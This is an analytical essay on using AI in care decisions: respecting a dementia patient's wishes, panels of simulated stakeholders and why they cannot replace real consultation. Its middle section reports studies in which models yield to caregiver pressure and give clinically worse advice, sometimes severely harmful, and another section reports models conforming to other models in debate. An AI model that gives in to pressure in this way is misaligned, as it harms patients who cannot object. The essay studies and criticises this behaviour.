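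### Protecting someone against their wishes

Paternalism means limiting a person's choices for that person's own good. An instruction to care about a resident's needs can encourage it, because "needs" could mean his need for safety or his need to go outside. Human proxies often favour protection. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78 per cent of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

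If the path is icy and the resident cannot understand the danger, the door should stay shut. But he is showing what he wants now by trying to go out. Suppose he wrote ten years ago that if he ever had dementia, he would want his family to keep him safe above all. A P4 would probably predict that he would want the door locked. Earp and colleagues say that carers should also ask about a patient's current attitudes, which may deserve separate weight. For a short walk at low risk, his present wish should probably prevail, because he is the one who will be distressed by waiting. His earlier view has a stronger claim when the decision is about an irreversible treatment.

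A model can also mention his wish without acting on it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), an experiment on AI advice to doctors, used an answer form with separate fields for whether the model acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values influenced its recommendation. An operator could require the door system to fill in the same two fields.

Models may also give way to whoever is talking to them. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, using 450 invented cases about older people, children and animals. A simulated caregiver asked a model for advice and, in some versions, kept pressing for a clinically worse option. Among cases the model had first answered well, this pressure raised the share that went wrong within five exchanges by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. An automated judge assessed the answers.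 Two medical trainees who checked a sample saw a smaller increase, so the true effect may be smaller.

Caregivers had the most harmful influence when they stressed what was practically manageable. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to inappropriate care in 65 per cent of cases when the caregiver raised that concern while asking for the worse option, compared with 34 per cent when the caregiver only asked for it. Workload is a legitimate interest, but a model told only about workload may compromise the patient's care without disclosing the tradeoff.

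In 112 cases about older people, the same request came either from the patient or from the patient's adult child. The increase in bad advice was 35.4 points for patients and 33.4 for their children, a difference well within the margin of error. The models apparently gave no more weight to a person's wishes about their own body than to a relative's wishes about it. The study counts yielding to the patient as a failure, although it can sometimes be a way of respecting them. That reason does not justify yielding to a relative. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models seldom asked what the patient wanted. They did so in 12.6 per cent of their first inappropriate answers and in 17.5 per cent of the final answers in conversations where their advice stayed appropriate.

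In the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences. Failures fell from 40 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57 to 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Such an instruction can therefore help, but many failures remained.

### The language of care

In the 2026 essay *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney accuse AI companies of "care-washing", or using the vocabulary of care to make products seem ethical when they mainly serve the company. Their examples include Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They worry that a system that sounds caring will keep people dependent on it and collect intimate data. They also fear that people will accept simulated company in place of a human relationship, and that caregivers,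 who are already poorly supported, will receive even less support.

They concede that AI can help caregivers and that the new vocabulary might draw attention to the value of their work. Developers could add that a model needs some description of good conduct, and that "attend to the person's well-being" is a better instruction than "keep the person talking". The essay gives no measurements of whether care language changes what models do, so it does not establish that the words are empty. But the company that uses them should have to show that they are not. A care home could ask whether the door system shortens residents' waits and gets the caretaker to them sooner, and whether the home has cut staff since the system arrived. It is fair to call the words empty if residents wait as long as before but now hear a kind voice.

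### Infants and animals

Substituted judgment has to begin with the question of what the patient would have decided, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls the counterfactual question. Infants and animals have never been able to decide about treatment, so there is no earlier judgment to recover. A P4 trained on a parent's or owner's messages would model the wrong individual. That leaves the best-interests standard, which requires evidence about what helps or harms the patient.

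Caregivers can sway models, which is a particular risk here because the patient can't object. In one of Mishra's conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 offered a parent an unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up milk, while repeating its medical objections. When models gave in to a worse option, the judge rated the potential harm as severe in 35 to 43 per cent of cases involving animals, compared with 9 to 18 per cent for children and 4 to 21 per cent for older people. A parent or owner is still the best source on how the patient has been eating, sleeping and moving, and a model can ask about these without adopting the caregiver's preferred treatment.

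## Panels of simulated stakeholders, and whether they can replace consultation

A simulated stakeholder tends to favour its own side, so an operator may simulate several and combine their responses. For the garden door, the panel might simulate the resident, his daughter, the caretaker and the woman down the corridor, and recommend when the door should open each morning. The transcript would resemble the minutes of a meeting, and a busy manager might be tempted not to hold a real meeting with these people.

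### Building a panel

Once the operator or a model has listed the panel's members, each one receives a role instruction. This may be just a label, such as "the resident's daughter", or a full page on what she values, what she would ask and which arguments she would never use.

The members also need a way to exchange arguments. They can write statements without seeing one another's, answer simultaneously in rounds, or speak in turn, with later speakers reading what earlier ones said. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models*, Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025) make visibility between participants a separate setting in their simulation of land-use policy, because real people often act on incomplete information about others. A simulated daughter will probably argue differently if she can read the caretaker's private worries about staffing.

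Finally, the operator needs a rule for turning the members' statements into a result. Members can vote, score each option or amend a proposal until everyone accepts it, or a separate run of the model can summarise what they wrote. The rule can affect the result as much as the arguments do. In one experiment in *Narration-of-Thought*, three simulated stakeholders debated each dilemma and then considered a draft compromise, which they never all accepted because each wanted a different change. When the software merged their changes into one proposal and allowed only a yes or no, all three accepted it in 78 of 82 debates. This may have been real compromise, since the merged proposal covered nearly every change they had asked for, but they could no longer ask for anything else.

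### Two panels on ventilators

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, describes a panel system called ADEPT and two debates it produced. In the test case, a group of English hospitals expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has only 32 machines. The panel had to recommend one of four policies:

1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess them every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient gets worse.
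2. Rank patients by likely survival and settle ties for the last ventilator with a lottery, in which people from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
3. Allocate ventilators once, by likely survival, and never withdraw one to give it to someone else.
4. Reassess and move ventilators as in policy 1, but add a point for essential workers.

Zohny wrote a file for each member that set out its principles, typical questions, decision criteria and forbidden arguments. OpenAI's o3 model played all the members, who made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret. The second debate had four of the same members and two new ones.

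| Member | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Policy 2 | Policy 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| Consequentialist | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Policy 2 | Not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Policy 2 | Not on the panel |
| Deontologist | Not on the panel | Policy 3 |
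| Legal adviser | Not on the panel | Policy 2 |

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but with different supporters and reasons. The first majority stressed discrimination against disabled patients, the wrongness of ending one patient's life to help another, and trust between families and staff. In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that English law did not support taking a ventilator from one patient to treat another, and the nurse and the consequentialist moved to the lottery. The paper's abstract reports changed final positions for four continuing members, but only three changed their votes.

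Two debates can show that a result is possible, but not how often it would occur. Zohny ran each panel once, with a setting that lets the model's output vary, so some members might have voted differently even if the panel had stayed the same. Suppose each of the four continuing members would choose one policy in 70 per cent of runs and another in 30 per cent. The chance that a member's vote differs between two runs is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and at least three of the four votes would differ in about 20 per cent of such comparisons. The new members may well have caused the changes, but testing this would require repeated runs of both panels. Because both new members joined at the same time, the debates also can't show which of them mattered.

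The shared result is just as hard to interpret. The lottery may be defensible from many points of view, or, as Zohny notes, o3 may lean towards policies that sound fair and uncontroversial, whichever member it is playing.

The transcripts are more useful than the votes, partly because they expose mistakes. The care ethicist cited studies inaccurately. In the first debate, the consequentialist calculated that the benefit of moving ventilators outweighed the harm to staff by about six to one. In the second, it put new figures on lawsuits and lost public trust and reached the opposite conclusion. It gave no data for either calculation. Several members also backed the lottery because it would let patients keep their ventilators, although the policy doesn't mention withdrawal. A real committee could have asked the author what the policy meant.

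### Whether a panel covers more values

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* measured whether a panel brings up more considerations than a single answer. In its system, EthosAgents, DeepSeek-R1 generates six personas for each case, a small model writes a comment as each persona, and the model under test combines the comments into an answer. The personas never reply to one another. The main test used 1,649 health scenarios and measured the percentage of relevant values that each answer covered.

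| Model | Baseline | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 21.1 |

The panel increased coverage for five models and reduced it for two. Some of the increase may be due to DeepSeek-R1, which is stronger than most of the models tested and may have supplied ideas they lacked.

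Describing the personas well mattered more than having many of them. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single persona raised coverage from 32.4 to 38.0 per cent, nearly half of the full gain. Three personas reached 43.7 per cent, almost as much as six. Six personas described without an ethical framework, emotion or stakeholder role covered only 36.4 per cent, less than one fully described persona.

In a separate test with LLaMA2-13B, EthosAgents also matched the spread of human opinion better than an earlier method, with a distance of 0.38 compared with 0.56, where 0 is a perfect match. Two human judges compared answers to 100 scenarios and clearly preferred EthosAgents to the baseline, but both were among the paper's authors, and they agreed only modestly with each other. None of these tests measured whether the answers led to better decisions.

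### An empty chair in a student assembly

A simulated stakeholder can also join a meeting of real people. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. The students had signed up because they cared about the subject, and no university staff or local residents took part. In a one-hour session, GPT-4o used a live transcript to propose three absent stakeholders. It then wrote what a chosen stakeholder would dispute or find missing, and a question for a panel of experts.

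The students strongly agreed that the tool started discussion about missing perspectives. After reading about Tony, a simulated small business owner, one student suggested that Tony did care about climate change but couldn't afford to put it first. Two groups later recommended questions about the cost to small businesses. The students' survey scores for empathy with people who held different views on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11. But the students had also spent the day talking to one another, and there was no comparison group without the tool.

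Some students found the simulated questions too general or too similar to their own, and the groups left out most of these questions. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to keep its questions "relatively general". Overreliance was a more serious worry. One student feared the tool could become a "poor substitute" for bringing in diverse people, and suggested that it list missing points instead of inventing characters. Fulay and Roy add that organisations might put less effort into recruiting a varied group.

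No business owners or university staff were asked whether the personas represented them. One student remarked that facilities workers know where a campus is wasteful. A simulated worker can make the same point, but only a real one could identify which building is wasteful.

### Theories in place of people

Some proposed panels represent moral theories instead of stakeholders. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes one with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate drafts an answer, the others revise it in turn, and all three score the results from 0 to 1. Each score is multiplied by the designer's confidence in that delegate's theory, and the answer with the highest total wins. The researchers tested only the scoring step, which reduced their measure of error by 57.3 per cent compared with a single prompt. The delegates' prompts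 contained worked examples and the single prompt did not, which may account for the improvement.

The weights make sense for theories because a designer can think one theory more likely to be right than another. The daughter's interests are not more or less likely to be true, so her weight has to depend on something else, such as how much the decision affects her. A designer can check a simulated utilitarian against utilitarian books, but to check a simulated daughter, the designer has to ask the real one what she thinks. ADEPT mixed theories with stakeholders, and neither of its panels included a patient or a relative.

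### Several members, one model

If a single model plays every member and holds a mistaken belief about ventilators, all six members may share it, and their agreement will make the mistake look well supported. Research on models that act as judges suggests how serious this can be. When the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

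independent votes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one.

Using different models helps, but only partly. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those values, a six-member panel would be equivalent to 1.6 independent votes if all its members came from one family and 2.2 if each came from a different family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

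These judges had reference answers to match, but a moral question may have none, and members with opposed instructions will disagree more about what to do. The figures are therefore most relevant to facts that the members take for granted, such as how slippery the garden path is. There may be an example in ADEPT, where the lottery policy did not specify whether treatment could be withdrawn and several members assumed that it could not. The virtue ethicist in the second debate seems to have been the only member who noticed the omission, and voted for policy 3 because no other policy guaranteed continued treatment.

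### Persuasion, conformity or drift

When panel members end up agreeing, some may have persuaded the others. They may also have gone along with whoever spoke first, or drifted towards the answer the model would have given without the panel.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, looked for conformity among three models assigning blame in 1,000 Reddit disputes. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round 66 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered second and could read Claude's verdict, agreement rose to nearly 90 per cent. When Claude answered second, agreement was about 40 per cent. In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 rarely gave up a verdict it had stated, but it readily adopted one that it read before answering.

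Models that reached agreement also came to cite more of the same values, which could reflect persuasion or copying. All three models are now old, and none reasoned at length before answering.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the activations of four models that had given in to a majority. The activations still represented an intermediate step behind each model's original answer, so a change in what a model writes does not show that it has dropped its earlier reasoning. A small change in the set-up could have a large effect. When the researchers hid one model's own earlier answer from it, the share of cases in which it gave in rose from 8 to 89 per cent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites research in which high-status personas were more persuasive, so a simulated doctor could win over the care home's panel through job title alone. It also cites research in which a single correct dissenter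 made others much less likely to yield.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found more evidence of drift. They put simulated Korean citizens in groups of six, three on each side of a policy question, and had them debate for three rounds. Between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. But for five of the six models tested, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each agent could see only its own earlier statements. On most questions, groups that started unanimous also ended close to groups that started evenly split. Much of the change that looked like the result of deliberation didn't depend on what other agents had written.

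The researchers then compared their agents with a real deliberation from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming went from 57.0 per cent at the start to 59.3 after participants studied the issue and 59.2 after three days of discussion. The simulations used records of 498 real survey respondents. Initial support in the simulations ranged from 29 to 89 per cent depending on the model, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result. With GPT-6-luna, for example, support fell from 69.5 to 45.0 per cent.

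The real event included expert presentations and moderators, so a short exchange of text could not reproduce all of it. This difference doesn't explain why five of the six models got the starting opinions wrong. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to raise arguments rather than predict public opinion. This is reasonable, though they had no data on real people's arguments to test it.

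### How the choice of members can settle the result

A panel's recommendation depends on which roles the operator includes, whether the members vote or the operator averages their scores. If the members vote three to two, replacing one of them can reverse the recommendation.

Letting a model choose the members doesn't remove this influence, because somebody still writes the instruction. Fulay and Roy required at least one stakeholder with little interest in sustainability. That was sensible for a group of enthusiasts, but it was still the designers' decision. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny asks who decides whether a persona is representative, and suggests that other people review the personas. Philosophers could review a simulated deontologist, but the best reviewers of a simulated care home resident would be residents, and asking them is already a form of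 consultation.

An operator can measure how much the result depends on each member by running the panel several times, then repeating this with one member left out at a time. With six members and 20 runs of each version, that takes 7 × 20 = 140 debates. If removing the caretaker usually reverses the recommendation, knowing this is more important for the manager than knowing the final vote. *AGORA* (2026) similarly uses simulated participants in public transport planning to see how outcomes respond to controlled changes, not to reproduce real behaviour. ADEPT changed its members only once, and EthosAgents varied only the number of members and how they were described, so neither shows how often changing the members would change a decision.

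### The argument for replacing consultation

The manager of the care home might argue as follows:

1. The home consults people to find out what they think and why.
2. A simulated panel can supply that information accurately enough.
3. Once the home has the information, it owes the people affected nothing more.

If all three premises were true, there would be no need to phone the daughter.

The first premise is incomplete. Consultation informs the decision-maker, but it also lets people learn about a decision, press for what they want and agree to share its burdens. When the manager asks the daughter about new door hours, the daughter learns that the hours may change.

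Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of information needed. A panel is a plausible source of reasons that people might give, but a poor guide to how many people hold a view or how discussion would change their minds, as the nuclear reactor comparison shows. It also tends to understate differences within groups, so rare views disappear, and it can't supply facts that only the people affected know. Young's warning about imagined positions also applies, since a manager who has read a convincing transcript may stop asking questions.

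The third premise would be false even if the simulation were perfect. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government that must consult a community can't fulfil that duty by asking a model what the community would say. Neuman calls this substitution "technocratic ventriloquism", despite being sympathetic to AI as a moral adviser. Neuman suggests that a language model might approach the impartiality of Rawls's veil of ignorance from the opposite direction, because its training text represents many identities and it has none of its own, but acknowledges that a model might sound impartial for other reasons, such as averaging its training text or repeating language that its developers rewarded.

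Even if a model predicted the daughter's answer word for word, she would not have given it herself. She would have had no chance to ask why the hours must change, to make her agreement depend on a second caretaker, or to change her mind after hearing the reply.

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what a statement means and how listeners receive it, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people have often reinforced the oppression of those they speak for. The manager may take a simulated resident's fluent, reasonable prose more seriously than what the real resident says.

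Alcoff held that people may sometimes speak for others, because staying silent also has effects and can be a way of avoiding responsibility. She asked speakers to examine their motives and position, remain accountable for what they say, and consider its effects. A model can't be accountable in this sense, so these duties fall on the home, which chose the panel's members and benefits from a quick decision.

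In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont criticised proposals to let small, randomly selected groups of citizens decide for everybody, because other citizens would have to defer blindly to conclusions they had no part in reaching. The objection is stronger against a simulated panel, because no citizen would have deliberated.

### What real participants add

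Real participants can correct mistakes. The daughter can explain that her father fell in the bathroom, not the garden, which might remove the main reason for locking the door. A simulated daughter can only repeat the notes or make something up.

Real stakeholders can also contest the choices on offer. If the daughter thinks the real problem is having a single caretaker on the morning shift, she can refuse to choose between six and seven and organise the other families. Some ADEPT members proposed changes, including a longer trial of treatment and fairer scores for disabled patients, but the ballot still contained only the four original policies, and no member could complain to a regulator or appeal afterwards.

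Participation can also give authority to a decision. If the families accept later hours after a fair discussion, the home can point to that agreement when one of them objects. It can't do this after a simulated vote, because none of the families took part. Neuman would accept a model that organises and compares perspectives, provided that the people affected can correct how it represents them, challenge the weight it gives them, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice.

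Real consultation often falls short of this. A home may hold its meeting when working relatives can't come, and one confident person may do most of the talking. A simulated panel could well contain a wider range of views. The home could use it beforehand to work out who would be missing, then reschedule the meeting and invite them.

### When there is nobody to ask, or no time

Simulation is most useful when no outside viewpoint is otherwise available. The door system can't call a meeting at six in the morning. Future residents can't comment on a building that the home is designing now, and an unconscious patient may have no family or friends. Nobody can have a duty to consult someone they can't reach, so the third premise is less of a problem here. A quick panel takes little time and might reveal something the system would otherwise have missed. It still shouldn't replace an available relative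 or advocate who knows the person.

Decision-makers often have more time to consult people than it seems. The hospitals in ADEPT's case had 72 hours, long enough to phone a disability organisation, several nurses and a lawyer. A health official facing a new epidemic could use a model to draft a list of likely objections to a lockdown within minutes, send it to the affected communities that morning, and spend the remaining time hearing from them what the list got wrong.

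Many urgent decisions are also predictable. The home knows that residents will sometimes stand at the garden door before breakfast, so it can ask them and their families in advance what they would want. The system could then apply their recorded answers and simulate a viewpoint only where those answers don't cover the situation.

If the system has to simulate someone, it should prefer an option that the staff can easily reverse, and the home should tell that person afterwards what the system assumed. The caretaker could show the daughter the lines the system wrote on her behalf. If she replies that she would rather get a phone call at six than have her father wait at a locked door, the caretaker can add her reply to the care notes for the system to use the next morning.
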